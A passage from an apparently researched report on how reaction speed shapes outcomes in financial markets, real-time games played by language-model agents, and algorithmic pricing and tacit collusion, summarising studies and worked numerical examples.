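Speed can also protect investors, because a market maker that updates its quotes quickly loses less to snipers and can offer a narrower spread. The best evidence comes from a natural experiment on the Stockholm exchange, described in *Trading Fast and Slow* (Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues, 2015). The exchange offered a faster connection, and the firms that bought it were mainly market makers. They used it to avoid bad trades, and trading became cheaper across the market, even for participants who hadn't bought the upgrade.

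In a second natural experiment, by contrast, trading costs fell when a few firms temporarily lost their speed advantage. In *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (2020), Shkilko and Sokolov studied periods when rain or snow disrupted the microwave links between Chicago and New York that gave these firms their advantage.

The two findings are compatible if the effect of speed depends on which traders become faster. In Stockholm, market makers became better at avoiding snipers, whereas the microwave links gave a few firms a head start over everyone else. The Stockholm result therefore does not show that every increase in speed narrows spreads.

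The London data support the defence only modestly. On trades outside races, the top six firms kept 0.35 basis points of the spread after later price changes, compared with 0.15 for other firms. Within races, the top six lost 1.70 basis points on their quotes and the others lost 1.93. The top six were better at cancelling, but snipers still often traded on their quotes before they could cancel them.

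Trading became much cheaper as computers replaced people on trading floors, but according to Aquilina and colleagues, most of the fall in costs appears to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms were still competing over milliseconds around 2010, so most of the savings came before they began competing over microseconds.

### Charging for the risk of old information

Old information can raise prices even when no faster trader is waiting to exploit it. In *Information Latency*, Subedi and Shrestha (2026) consider lenders and insurers who must set a price using accurate but old data. They define information latency as the time since the decision maker's last observation. It measures the age of the information rather than the agent's response time, though a slow response makes the information older.

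If a borrower's financial condition drifts randomly, the uncertainty about it grows with the time since the lender last looked. After a delay of τ, the variance is σ²τ, where σ² measures how quickly the condition changes. A lender who dislikes risk will demand extra compensation of

premium = ½ · γ · β² · σ² · τ

Here γ is the lender's aversion to risk, and β is how strongly its profit depends on the borrower's condition. The premium grows in proportion to the delay. If the borrower's condition tends to return to a normal level, the premium grows more slowly and eventually levels off.

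Suppose two lending agents compete for the same customer, and the premium each needs grows by 0.1 cents for every second its information ages. The agent with 5-second-old information needs 0.5 cents, while the agent with 31-second-old information needs 3.1 cents. The first agent wins the customer by charging just under 3.1 cents and keeps about 2.6 cents as profit. Subedi and Shrestha show that, with any number of competitors, the agent with the lowest cost wins the business at a price set by the second-lowest cost.

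Because the price depends on the slower lender, the customer gains nothing if the faster lender reduces its delay from 5 seconds to 1, but the price falls to about 1 cent if the slower lender reduces its delay from 31 seconds to 10. In the sniping model, investors gain nothing when all firms speed up equally, because snipers use speed to take a fixed prize from one another, whereas the lenders use it to reduce their own uncertainty.

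Subedi and Shrestha isolate the price of risk by assuming all competitors make the same forecast. In practice, fresher information usually changes the forecast too. A lender that knows a borrower has just lost a job can refuse the loan and leave it to a slower lender, much as a fast market maker can cancel a quote while snipers trade against its slower rivals' quotes. The model leaves out this extra loss to the slower firm, and the paper presents no data, so it doesn't show how large the premium is in any real market.

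Uneven intervals between price checks make an agent's information older on average, even when the average interval is the same. If an agent checks exactly every 30 seconds, its information is 15 seconds old on average. If it alternates between gaps of 5 and 55 seconds, the average gap is still 30 seconds, but the average age rises to about 25 seconds because a randomly timed decision is more likely to fall in a long gap. An operator who looks only at the average number of updates per minute would miss this difference.

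### Where language-model agents can compete

Language models are far too slow to race on a stock exchange. The fastest model that Wang and colleagues timed took more than two thousand times as long as the fastest reaction in the London data. Traders have become faster since 2015 and now measure some advantages in nanoseconds, or billionths of a second, according to Aquilina and colleagues. A language model can still help write a trading program or decide what it should trade, but the program that races has to be a conventional one.

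Agents have more opportunity to profit in slower markets such as Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If exactly one of three candidates must win an election, one share in each is certain to pay $1 in total. If the shares cost 50, 30 and 17 cents, a trader who buys all three pays 97 cents and makes 3 cents before any fees, whoever wins.

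*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) used Polymarket's public transaction records to look for such inconsistencies. It found them both within single markets and between related ones, and estimated that traders had made about $40 million from them. Some of those traders may have noticed a relationship that others missed, so the figure doesn't measure profits from speed alone. But speed does reduce the risk that somebody else buys the 17-cent shares after a trader has bought the other two, which would leave the trader with a bet on the election instead of a certain profit.

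Faster agents can also profit from news on prediction markets. Suppose a court publishes a ruling that settles one of Polymarket's questions, and a trader takes ten seconds to cancel a quote that the ruling has made outdated. An agent that reads the ruling and responds in 5.5 seconds, like Ben's, can trade at the old price, while one that needs 31 seconds, like Ana's, arrives too late. A language model is most useful when the news needs interpretation. For a contract on the price of bitcoin, a simple program that monitors a price feed would beat both agents.

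Some cryptocurrency exchanges also have price gaps that last seconds, because they process trades in blocks. Many of them run on Ethereum, a blockchain that adopted a twelve-second interval between blocks in 2022. Between blocks, an exchange's prices can fall behind those elsewhere. A fast response helps a trader exploit the gap, but traders also pay for an early place in the block, so the fastest doesn't necessarily win.

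Evidence that language models can trade profitably is much weaker than evidence that these gaps exist. In late 2025, Nof1 ran a contest called *Alpha Arena*, in which six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000, and four lost money. The models made decisions every few minutes, so the contest mostly tested their judgement rather than their speed. Newer models have since replaced all six.

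An agent that posts quotes risks more than one that only accepts them, because its offers stay open while it computes a response. In the earlier example, it would lose every race and would need a half-spread of 10 cents to break even. Its operator could avoid some of these losses by having the language model set the price and letting a conventional program cancel the quote as soon as a related price moves.

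## When thinking longer costs more than it gains

A market maker loses money if its agent sets prices too slowly or too carelessly. Any agent in a real-time setting must similarly decide when to stop thinking. More reasoning usually improves a decision, but the situation can change while the agent reasons and make the decision useless.

### The best time to stop

A simple model multiplies the two effects:

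value of deciding after t seconds = quality after t seconds × chance that the decision still applies

Suppose Ana's agent is working out what to offer for a shop's last laptop. A perfectly prepared offer would save her $60, and an offer prepared for t seconds would save her 60 · (1 − e^(−t/10)) dollars. Other buyers want the laptop too, and one of them buys it at a random moment, after a minute on average. The chance that it is still for sale after t seconds is e^(−t/60). The last column of the table shows what happens if faster rivals buy the laptop after ten seconds on average.

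| Thinking time | Saving if the laptop is still there | Expected saving, slow rivals | Expected saving, fast rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | $24 | $22 | $14 |
| 7 s | $30 | $27 | $15 |
| 20 s | $52 | $37 | $7 |
| 30 s | $57 | $35 | $3 |
| 60 s | $60 | $22 | under $1 |

Against slow rivals, the agent should think for about 20 seconds. The exact optimum is

best t = τ · ln(1 + T ÷ τ)

where τ is the time scale on which thinking improves the offer (10 seconds) and T is the average time before a rival buys. With T at 60 seconds, the best thinking time is 19.5 seconds. With T at 10 seconds, it is 6.9. The rivals have become six times as fast, but the agent should cut its thinking time only to about a third, because a very hasty offer saves almost nothing even if it arrives in time.

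If Ana pays for a fast tier that doubles her agent's output speed, τ falls to 5 seconds and the best thinking time against slow rivals falls to 12.8 seconds. In that time, the agent can do reasoning that used to take almost 26 seconds. It should therefore use the extra speed partly to answer sooner and partly to think more.

In the model, a late decision is worth nothing, but in practice it can cause a loss, as when an agent buys at a price that has since become bad. The model also treats the time of the laptop's sale as unpredictable. An agent that knows the deadline should use all the time available.

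### Trading algorithms in a market that keeps moving

Researchers had been comparing automated traders for two decades, often in simulated markets that ignored computing time. In *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, Rollins and Cliff (2020) tested whether the established ranking holds when that time is counted. They compared four well-known algorithms by average profit. ZIC, the simplest, quotes random prices at which it can't make a loss. ZIP adjusts its profit margin as it watches the market, and GDX and AA are later, more complex designs.

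The first experiments used BSE, a simulator that calls on one trader at a time and changes nothing else in the market until that trader has answered. The simulated clock advances by the same small amount whether the answer took a millisecond or ten seconds. In this market, AA came first, followed by GDX, ZIP and ZIC.

Rollins and Cliff then rewrote the simulator so that each trader runs on its own thread, computing independently of the others. ZIP now came first, followed by AA and then ZIC, which picks its prices at random. GDX dropped from second place to last. By the time a slow algorithm has calculated its best order, a simpler one may have already traded and changed the market. Rollins and Cliff's follow-up, *Methods Matter* (2020), based on more than a million simulated market sessions, reports that a trader with no intelligence routinely outperforms AI-based ones.

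The new ranking depends on how the researchers implemented the algorithms, not only on the algorithms themselves. They wrote everything in Python, where the threads take turns on one processor, so a faster version of GDX might regain its place. Cliff had also published ZIP, the new winner, in 1997, but the simulator's code is public, so others can check the result.

### Trading precision for speed

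Language models offer a finer choice than fast or slow, because operators can round the numbers in only part of a model. The method of Kang and colleagues does this layer by layer. It first measures how much each layer's output changes when the layer uses four-bit instead of sixteen-bit numbers:

error = ‖sixteen-bit output − four-bit output‖ ÷ ‖sixteen-bit output‖

Switching any layer to four bits saves roughly the same amount of time, so the method switches the layers with the smallest errors first and leaves the rest at eight bits. The operator decides what share of the layers to switch.

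Kang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. The first is a simulated stock market that uses Nvidia and Amazon share prices from a single day in August 2024. When the spread exceeds 2%, the agents decide whether to trade, and those that answer sooner get better prices. The second is the fighting game Street Fighter, in which the adjusted model plays against its own 16-bit version. The researchers used a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters for trading and one with 3 billion for fighting.

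| Layers at four bits | Trading: latency | Daily yield | Fighting: latency | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 801 ms | 23.1% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.5% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | not given | not given | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 503 ms | 0% | 153 ms | 0% |

Both tasks have a best setting in the middle, as the simple model predicts, but the evidence for exactly where it lies is weak. Each pair of models played 40 matches, so the difference between winning 72.5% and 80% is three matches, and the trading results come from one day. But the collapse at higher settings is much too large to be due to chance.

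The first row shows the benefit of speed most clearly. Using eight-bit numbers barely affects a model's answers, but it cut the fighter's latency from 349 to 222 milliseconds, and the faster version won 29 of 40 matches against the slower one. If the two were equally good, the chance of such a result would be well under 1%.

Cutting a model's response time below about 200 milliseconds worsens its judgement without any benefit from the extra speed, because a character in the game needs that long to complete an action.

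Responding faster didn't help a poor trader either. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.3% in a day when it took 619 milliseconds to respond and 12.9% when it took 394. Kang and colleagues conclude that answering faster can increase the losses of an agent that makes bad decisions. However, an even faster version, at 386 milliseconds, lost only 7.3%, so other factors must have mattered too.

### A shooting game that doesn't wait

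*ROAR*, the benchmark from Wang and colleagues, extends the comparison to several agents that act at once. It runs the game and each agent on separate threads. The game advances at a fixed interval and checks whether each agent has supplied a new action. If an agent has, its character carries out the action for one step; otherwise the character stands still.

The researchers used steps of 250 milliseconds (roughly human reaction time) and 40 milliseconds (a common update interval in robotics), and compared both with a turn-based version. In the competitive level, four agents fight to be the last survivor, and three quarters of the score depends on defeating opponents. In the cooperative level, four agents collect coins while automatic turrets shoot at them. Scores run from 0 to 1. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the test compares slower and faster models rather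 than longer and shorter reasoning.

| Model | Median latency | Competition: turn-based / 250 ms / 40 ms | Cooperation: turn-based / 250 ms / 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.82 / 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.78 / 0.13 / 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 s | 0.18 / 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.05 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.54 / 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.31 / 0.07 / 0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.09 / 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
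| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.07 / 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.05 / 0.02 / 0.00 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the slowest model and still won the competition at every speed. At 40 milliseconds per step it scored 0.54, while Gemma, which responds fifty times as fast, scored 0.11. Gemini's slowness reduced its score by about a third and the share of its shots that hit something from 82% to 23%. But Gemma and Claude Haiku hit nothing at any speed, which gave Gemini plenty of time to respond.

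The small models probably gained in competition because their strong opponents had become less dangerous. The gains don't show that the small models played better in real time, since a program that acted at random also improved from 0.09 to 0.12 in a separate test, exactly as Qwen did.

Gemini did much worse at cooperation. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in its score to the difficulty of coordinating in time, but its score also dropped from 0.93 to 0.16 on a similar level that it played alone. A more likely reason is that turrets, unlike rival language models, don't slow down. Once a turret had locked on to Gemini's character, it hit the character 31% of the time in the turn-based game and 89% of the time at 40 milliseconds per step.

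Slow agents are also hurt because characters stand still between actions. With 40-millisecond steps, an agent that answers every 3.2 seconds acts in about one step out of eighty. Its character is active for less than four seconds of a five-minute game, compared with about 23 seconds when steps last 250 milliseconds. ROAR therefore measures how rarely a slow agent acts as well as how stale its information is.

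### Simple rules and added delays

A rule-based bot that answers in a fraction of a millisecond did better than every language model in real-time cooperation, scoring about 0.34 at both speeds. In the turn-based game, the bot scored 0.33 and Gemini scored more than twice that. The bot used only information that the models also had, and it had to turn and aim step by step as they did.

In this game, mid-sized language models again offered the best compromise between speed and quality. When each step lasted 250 milliseconds, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B cooperated better than the other language models, scoring 0.18 and 0.19 with median latencies of 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. The much faster Gemma E4B scored 0.02, and the much slower Gemini scored 0.13.

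Models differ in more than speed, so Wang and colleagues also delayed the answers of a single model, Qwen 3.5 27B, in runs with 250-millisecond steps. Its average score fell from 0.33 with no added delay to 0.29 with a quarter of a second, 0.18 with one second and 0.12 with three. Over the same range, the share of steps in which it supplied a new action fell from 74% to 8%. This is the study's best evidence that latency itself lowers scores.

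In that test, the opponents in the competitive level were the fast rule-based bots. With three seconds of added delay, Qwen had about the same latency as Gemini, and Qwen's competitive score fell from 0.38 to 0.16. Gemini might therefore have done worse than 0.54 if it had faced opponents that were both fast and competent.

The same delays hardly matter in two other games. Wang and colleagues applied the 40-millisecond clock to a building game and a cooking game, again with Gemini. Its success rate fell from 70% to 5% in ROAR, but only from 45% to 40% in the building game, where a half-built wall stays in place while the agent thinks. In the cooking game it stayed at 55%.

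### Better coordination can arrive too late

Developers often improve a team of agents by giving one model control of all of them, or by running each model inside an agent framework. Both methods slow the agents' responses. In ROAR, a central controller receives what all four characters see and chooses all their actions, which raised Gemini's median latency from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds. Central control improved cooperation when the game was turn-based. The gain shrank when the game ran in 250-millisecond steps and nearly vanished with 40-millisecond steps, where separate agents sometimes did better.

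The framework had a similar effect on Gemini, helping considerably in the turn-based game and slightly at 250 milliseconds, but making its results worse at 40 milliseconds. For the small Qwen 3.5 9B, the framework added only about 90 milliseconds to its response time and raised its cooperative score from 0.00 to 0.05 at 250 milliseconds. A fast agent has time for more elaborate reasoning than a slow one, even if it uses that reasoning less well.

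Extra information can also slow an agent down. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini depth and sound in addition to pictures and text, its latency rose from 3.0 to 3.8 seconds. Its average score rose from 0.86 to 0.90 in the turn-based game but stayed at 0.18 in real time.

### The same games paused and running

In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of games and a much slower model. They built 180 tasks from six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, and ran each one with the game paused during each response, at normal speed, and at 1.5 and 2 times normal speed. A score of 100 means the agent reached a reference target, such as passing 25 pipes in a game about a flapping bird.

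The main comparison is between GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned for about 19 seconds per response, and Jev, which took about half a second. Jev is a decision model that scores a list of permitted actions instead of writing an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six games when they were paused, but when they were running, it averaged 1.51 points and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1 Sol also cost 51 cents per task, compared with about 1 cent for Jev.

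This reverses the order that Wang and colleagues found in competition, where the slow, strong model stayed ahead. Several differences could explain the reversal. GPT-6.1 Sol took six times as long as Gemini, and it played against the game, which doesn't slow down. In these games, each command also stays in effect until the next one arrives, so Mario keeps running toward an enemy while the model is still generating its next command.

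Pan and colleagues distinguish latency from action age, which is the time from the observation to the moment the action takes effect. The two can differ in the game Snake because the snake moves only every 667 milliseconds. In one game, turning left was safe when the model observed the board, but the answer took 824 milliseconds and missed the next move. By the time the snake turned, it hit an obstacle. An answer in 700 milliseconds would also have missed that move, while one in 650 would have been in time. When a game, market or auction processes actions only at intervals, a small gain in speed can therefore change the outcome only if it gets the answer in before an earlier update.

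Speed alone didn't produce good play. The fastest model in the study answered in a quarter of a second and averaged 7.42, while StartLux 27B took 0.82 seconds and had the highest average, 16.62. The bird game was an exception to the pattern, since Jev did no worse when the game kept running. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because the agent can schedule several flaps in advance. An agent that has planned the next few seconds can use them to think.

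### Acting while still reasoning

An agent can act while it continues to reason, so it doesn't have to choose when to stop thinking. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs several copies of one model in parallel with a shared memory. In the shooting game Doom, one copy plans what to do, such as turning until it is aiming at the enemy on the right. A second copy turns the latest version of that plan into a command for each new image of the game. The second copy can use the first's unfinished reasoning without processing the text again.

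The researchers compared this combined agent with one that writes a short paragraph before every action and one that acts immediately without reasoning. They report that the combined agent reacted much faster than the one that wrote first, while keeping the benefits of reasoning. They don't claim that it plays especially well by the game's standards.

The clearest measurements come from monitoring computer logs for faults, such as a program that uses more and more memory. An ordinary agent built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B waited for the end of the log and got 21 of 34 cases right. The combined agent got 19 right and answered after seeing 55% of the log on average. An ordinary agent allowed to answer early got only 16 right, after seeing 59% of the log.

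The combined agent also needed less than half as many sequential steps as the ordinary one, 3,837 compared with 8,452. It saved time mainly by running about two copies at once, so both agents produced nearly the same total amount of text.

Longer reasoning hurt accuracy in this task. Without instructions to ignore unrelated problems and keep its reasoning short, the model fell behind the incoming logs and got fewer than 10% of cases right.

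Yakushev and colleagues also warn that the fast part of such an agent may do something harmful before the slower part has finished checking it. For example, a shopping agent could send "accepted" while another copy is still reading the returns policy.

### Learning when to think

No fixed division between thinking and acting can suit every situation, but an agent can be trained to decide for itself how to divide its time. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Snake and on Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. They measured time in tokens. At the slowest speed, the game moved after every 400 tokens the model generated, and at the fastest, after every 50.

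The same model, trained only on games that wait for the player to move, lost at least 97% of its score as the game sped up to the fastest setting. AgileThinker, a design in which one thread reasons continuously while another acts on its unfinished reasoning, lost about 60% on familiar tasks. The model trained under time pressure lost 18%. AgileThinker started from the model trained on games that wait, so its poor result may reflect that training more than the design.

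Schneider and colleagues added the three parts of the training one at a time. In Snake at the fastest speed, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.55 when the model practised on games that keep running. It rose to 0.60 when the model also received new observations in the middle of its reasoning, and to 0.85 when the training began slowly and gradually sped up. At a slower speed of 200 tokens, adding the observations raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94, the largest gain after the first step. On a version of Snake that the model hadn't practised, it scored only 0.60 at the fastest speed, even with all three parts.

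Some reasoning was worthwhile even when time was shortest. At every speed, models that had learned to reason under time pressure matched or beat a model that had learned to act without reasoning.

Training on turn-based games can still improve real-time play. Wang and colleagues trained the small Gemma E4B on a turn-based level of ROAR, and its real-time score with 250-millisecond steps rose from zero to 0.14. But Gemma answered without reasoning, in about 68 milliseconds, so the training could improve its choices without teaching it to think longer.

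### Thinking between games

A slow model can also help a fast one without taking part in the action. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failed games, try other moves from saved positions while the game was paused, and write short instructions for Jev to use next time. One instruction for Mario was to release the jump button before starting another jump. The researchers kept a new set of instructions only if it raised Jev's score on separate tasks.

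After two rounds, Jev's average on held-out tasks had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. The process cost about $24. In a one-round comparison, a full round with practice raised the average to 19.35, while instructions that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote without trying them out left it at 13.08. The final instructions also helped other models. StartLux 4B improved from 12.22 to 25.05, though the larger StartLux 27B got worse at two of the games.

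A shop could use the same arrangement by having a slow model review the day's failed negotiations overnight and write rules for its fast sales agent. The rules would be harder to test, because the method relies on returning to a saved position and trying something else. A shop can't rerun yesterday's negotiation to find out whether the customer would have paid $10 more, so it would have to test the rules on simulated or real buyers.

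## Reaction speed in repeated pricing and cooperation

When two shops compete on price week after week, a shop that revises its prices only once a week can earn more against a faster rival than it would if both were equally fast. Its slowness commits it to its current price while the rival responds. In a race for a single customer, the slower shop would lose sales because it couldn't react in time.

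### How a slow price softens competition

Suppose two shops sell similar refurbished laptops, and each shop's sales are

sales = 1 − own price + ½ × rival's price

Here, "price" means the markup over cost. One unit of price could be $100, and one unit of sales 100 laptops a week. If the rival charges p, a shop makes the most profit by charging ½ + p ÷ 4, so its best price rises by 25 cents for every dollar its rival adds.

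If both shops set prices at the same moment, they end up at 0.667, where each price is the best reply to the other. If instead one shop reprices once a week and the other reacts at once, the slow shop knows that the fast one will answer any price p with ½ + p ÷ 4. The slow shop's profit is therefore p × (1.25 − 0.875p), which is highest at p = 0.714, and the fast shop answers with 0.679.

| Timing | Slow shop: price, profit | Fast shop: price, profit |
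|---|---|---|
| Both set prices together | 0.667, 0.444 | 0.667, 0.444 |
| One is slow, the other reacts at once | 0.714, 0.446 | 0.679, 0.460 |
| Both charge the price that maximises joint profit | 1, 0.500 | 1, 0.500 |

The slow shop gains about $20 a week and the fast shop about $160, both at their customers' expense. The slow shop can profitably raise its price because the fast shop will follow it part of the way up. The fast shop gains more because it can set its price slightly below the slow shop's, which won't change for a week.

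The gain depends on the slow shop being unable to change its price. Once the fast shop has settled on 0.679, the slow shop's most profitable price is 0.670, not 0.714. If the slow shop could quietly change its price at any time, the fast shop would expect it to, and both prices would fall back to 0.667.

Reacting fast is a disadvantage when the shops compete on quantity instead of price. Suppose the two shops order stock and sell it all at whatever price clears the market, which is 1 minus the total quantity. If they order simultaneously, each orders 0.333 and earns 0.111. If one shop signs a binding order first and the other reacts to it, the committed shop orders 0.5 and earns 0.125, while the other orders 0.25 and earns 0.0625. The fast reactor loses almost half of the profit it would earn under simultaneous ordering, because a large order by one shop makes the other cut back, whereas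 a high price encourages it to charge more. Customers benefit, since the market price falls from 0.333 to 0.25.

### How much faster is fast enough

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model the cases between simultaneous pricing and instant reaction. The slow firm chooses its price to maximise

(1 − α) × profit at the rival's current price + α × profit once the rival has reacted

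where α is roughly the share of customers who arrive after the fast firm has had a chance to reprice. In the laptop example, the slow shop's best price is then 10 ÷ (15 − α).

Suppose customers arrive evenly and the slow shop reprices weekly. If its rival reprices daily, α is 6/7 and the slow shop charges 0.707. If its rival reprices hourly, α is 167/168 and the slow shop charges 0.714. Daily repricing already produces about 85% of the possible increase in the slow shop's price. It makes practically no difference whether the rival's agent needs 5 seconds or 31 to work out its price. On a stock exchange, by contrast, a lead of a few microseconds can decide who makes the trade.

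### Prices at five online retailers

To find out how often real firms reprice, Brown and MacKay collected about 3.6 million hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drugs at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They identify the retailers only by letter in their results.

| Retailer | How often it can reprice | Average price for the same product |
|---|---|---|
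| A | Within the hour | Baseline |
| B | Within the hour | 6.6% above A |
| C | Daily, early in the morning | 9.6% above A |
| D | Weekly, early on Sunday | 28% above A |
| E | Weekly, early on Sunday | 33% above A |

The faster retailers charged less, as the model predicts. They also seemed to follow the slower ones. When D changed the price of a product, A made 13% more changes than usual to its own price for that product over the next three days, and B made 34% more. Most of this reaction took two or three days to appear, so a retailer that can reprice within the hour may still take days to react to a rival.

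Speed probably isn't the only reason for gaps of around 30%. With only five retailers, any other difference between the fast and slow ones could produce the same pattern. Brown and MacKay compared packages that differed only in the number of tablets, and found that shipping and distribution costs didn't explain most of the gaps. But they acknowledge that the slower retailers' customers may be different, for example by being less sensitive to price.

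The researchers estimated the effect on the whole market by fitting a demand model to the data and simulating a market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously. Compared with that market, the actual differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus (the benefit to customers beyond what they pay) by 4%. These figures come from a simulation, not from measurements before and after a retailer became faster.

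A regulator who looks only at which firm is cheapest could miss this effect. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown point out that a fast algorithm can look competitive because the firm using it charges less than its rivals, even though the algorithm may raise every firm's price.

### Why a firm might stay slow

Unlike the shop that lost laptop sales by replying second, a shop that reprices slowly may not have good reason to catch up. In the laptop example, if the slower shop repriced as fast as its rival, both prices would return to 0.667 and its profit would fall from 0.446 to 0.444.

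The loss is larger when customers switch shops more readily. In Brown and MacKay's own example, each firm's sales equal 1 minus its price plus its rival's price. Each firm earns 1 if they are equally fast. If one reprices twice as often, the slower firm charges 1.2 and earns 1.08, while the faster one charges 1.1 and earns 1.21. So either firm would pay up to 21% of its profit to become the faster one when both are slow, and up to 8% to become the slower one when both are fast.

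This argument assumes that demand and costs stay the same. A shop that can't reprice for a week also can't respond when its supplier raises prices or a product suddenly becomes popular. If the resulting losses are large enough, both shops will want fast repricing even though it makes them compete harder.

### Fast programs with fixed rules

A fast pricing program can also commit its operator to a rule. The program may apply the rule every minute while the operator revises it only once a month. In Brown and MacKay's example, suppose both firms adopt the rule

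own price = 1 + ⅓ × rival's price

Both prices settle at 1.5, the price a cartel would choose, and each firm earns 1.5 instead of 1. Neither can do better by changing its rule. If one firm cuts its price by 30 cents, the other's program cuts by 10 cents, so the first firm attracts too few extra customers to make up for the lower price. The firms don't need to communicate, and their rules include no special punishment for cheating.

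Such simple rules can also support many other prices, so the example shows that cartel prices are possible rather than likely. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, make a stronger prediction from a model in which two sellers choose rules that react almost instantly, and each seller can revise its rule only occasionally, at random times.

The simplest version has only a competitive price and a monopoly price. Suppose shop A always charges the competitive price. Shop B does better by matching whatever A charges than by always charging the competitive price too. Matching costs B nothing at first, because A's price is low, and when A next revises its rule, it will see that B would match a higher price. A then does best by adopting the matching rule too and starting at the monopoly price. Always charging the competitive price therefore can't last as an equilibrium.

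Lamba and Zhuk show that when sellers can choose among more than two prices, both still earn more than under ordinary competition, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more. The result assumes that sellers plan for their rival's future revisions and that they can learn the rival's rule by quickly trying out different prices at almost no cost. A seller that can't tell whether its rival is following a matching rule or matched its price by coincidence may never raise its price.

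One fast program may be enough to raise prices if its operator can commit to a threat. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), Brown and MacKay study a fast firm that chooses a rule that makes a high price most profitable for a rival that cares only about its immediate profit.

Suppose the fast laptop shop's program charges 0.95 as long as the slow shop charges 1.25, and otherwise sells at cost. The slow shop complies because it earns 0.281 by doing so, and could earn at most 0.25 against a rival selling at cost. The fast shop then earns 0.641, more than the 0.5 it would get from an equal cartel, while the slow shop earns much less than the 0.444 it would make if both set prices at the same time. The threat works only if the program reacts before the slow shop can profit from a price cut and the fast shop really would sell at cost.

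Evidence from German petrol stations is more consistent with higher margins coming from pricing rules at both stations than from a speed advantage at one. Lamba and Zhuk cite a study which found that, in markets with two stations, pricing algorithms raised margins only if both stations adopted them. If one station's greater speed were enough to raise margins, they should have risen after the first adoption.

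### Learning to charge more at random times

Pricing programs may also arrive at high prices without anyone designing a rule to produce them. Most simulations of this process have the programs reprice simultaneously or take turns. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) instead simulates two firms that reprice at random moments.

Each firm has its own random clock. When a firm's clock goes off, that firm reprices, and the other reprices at the same moment with probability q. At q = 0 the two firms practically never reprice together, and at q = 1 they always do. Both reprice equally often on average, so the experiment tests the effect of repricing at different moments, not of one firm being slower.

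The firms use Q-learning, a simple method that keeps an estimate of how profitable each price is. A firm usually chooses the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. At its next update, it revises the estimate only for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × (average profit since the last update + 0.95 × best estimate now available)

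Conjeaud and colleagues measure the outcome with a collusion index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when both firms charge the competitive price and 1 when both charge the monopoly price.

The simplest programs in the study have no information about the rival's prices, but when they reprice at the same time, they can still spend long periods at high prices. After a low price proves profitable for one program, both switch to low prices and their profits fall. Their estimates of the profit from low prices then drop until, at about the same time, both programs rate high prices as better. They raise their prices together and earn more, which keeps prices high for a while.

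Random timing breaks this cycle. If one program raises its price while the other's is still low, it loses customers and learns to avoid the high price. At q = 0, the programs did no better than competitive pricing. In a demonstration with only two prices, Conjeaud and colleagues switched a pair of programs from simultaneous to independent updates after 100,000 rounds, and the pair failed to return to high prices together.

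Programs that observe their rival's price can learn to punish price cuts, which makes high prices more stable. The researchers tested two versions, one that reacts to the rival's current price and one that reacts to the rival's average price since the program's own last update. They trained each program for a million updates, then forced one program to cut its price and compared what followed with the behaviour of untrained programs.

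Programs that reacted to the current price kept the index very high even at q = 0, and consistently answered a price cut with cuts of their own before returning to high prices. When programs had only the average price, this pattern appeared at high values of q but almost disappeared at low values, where the index was barely above that of programs that set prices at random. An average makes it harder to connect a rival's price cut with the reaction to it, especially when the two programs update at different times.

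Random timing lowers prices in these results, while unequal timing raises them in Brown and MacKay's, because the firms have different information about their rivals. Brown and MacKay's slow firm knows how its rival will react and plans for it. The simplest Q-learning programs have no such information, so updating at different times only makes it harder for them to coordinate.

Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that regulators could add random delays to price updates, or that platforms could publish average prices instead of current ones. They also point to two policies for petrol stations. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change prices simultaneously once a day, and most academic studies associate the policy with higher prices. Germany publishes petrol prices without requiring simultaneous changes, and its policy seems to have increased competition. The two markets differ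 in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Simulations of this kind also leave out much of what makes learning difficult in real markets. In *Algorithmic collusion*, a review of the earlier evidence, Dorner (2021) argues that simple markets let researchers use simple algorithms and avoid problems that could prevent collusion elsewhere. A shop that reprices hourly would need more than a century to make a million updates. A program would therefore have to learn mostly in simulation, or start with much more knowledge than a Q-learning program has.

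### When a quick response deters cheating

High prices last in these simulations because the programs react quickly to a price cut. The same logic applies to cooperation in general. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side earns R per unit of time while both cooperate and P while both defect. A side that defects while the other still cooperates earns T, which is more than R. The other side responds only after its reaction lag, L.

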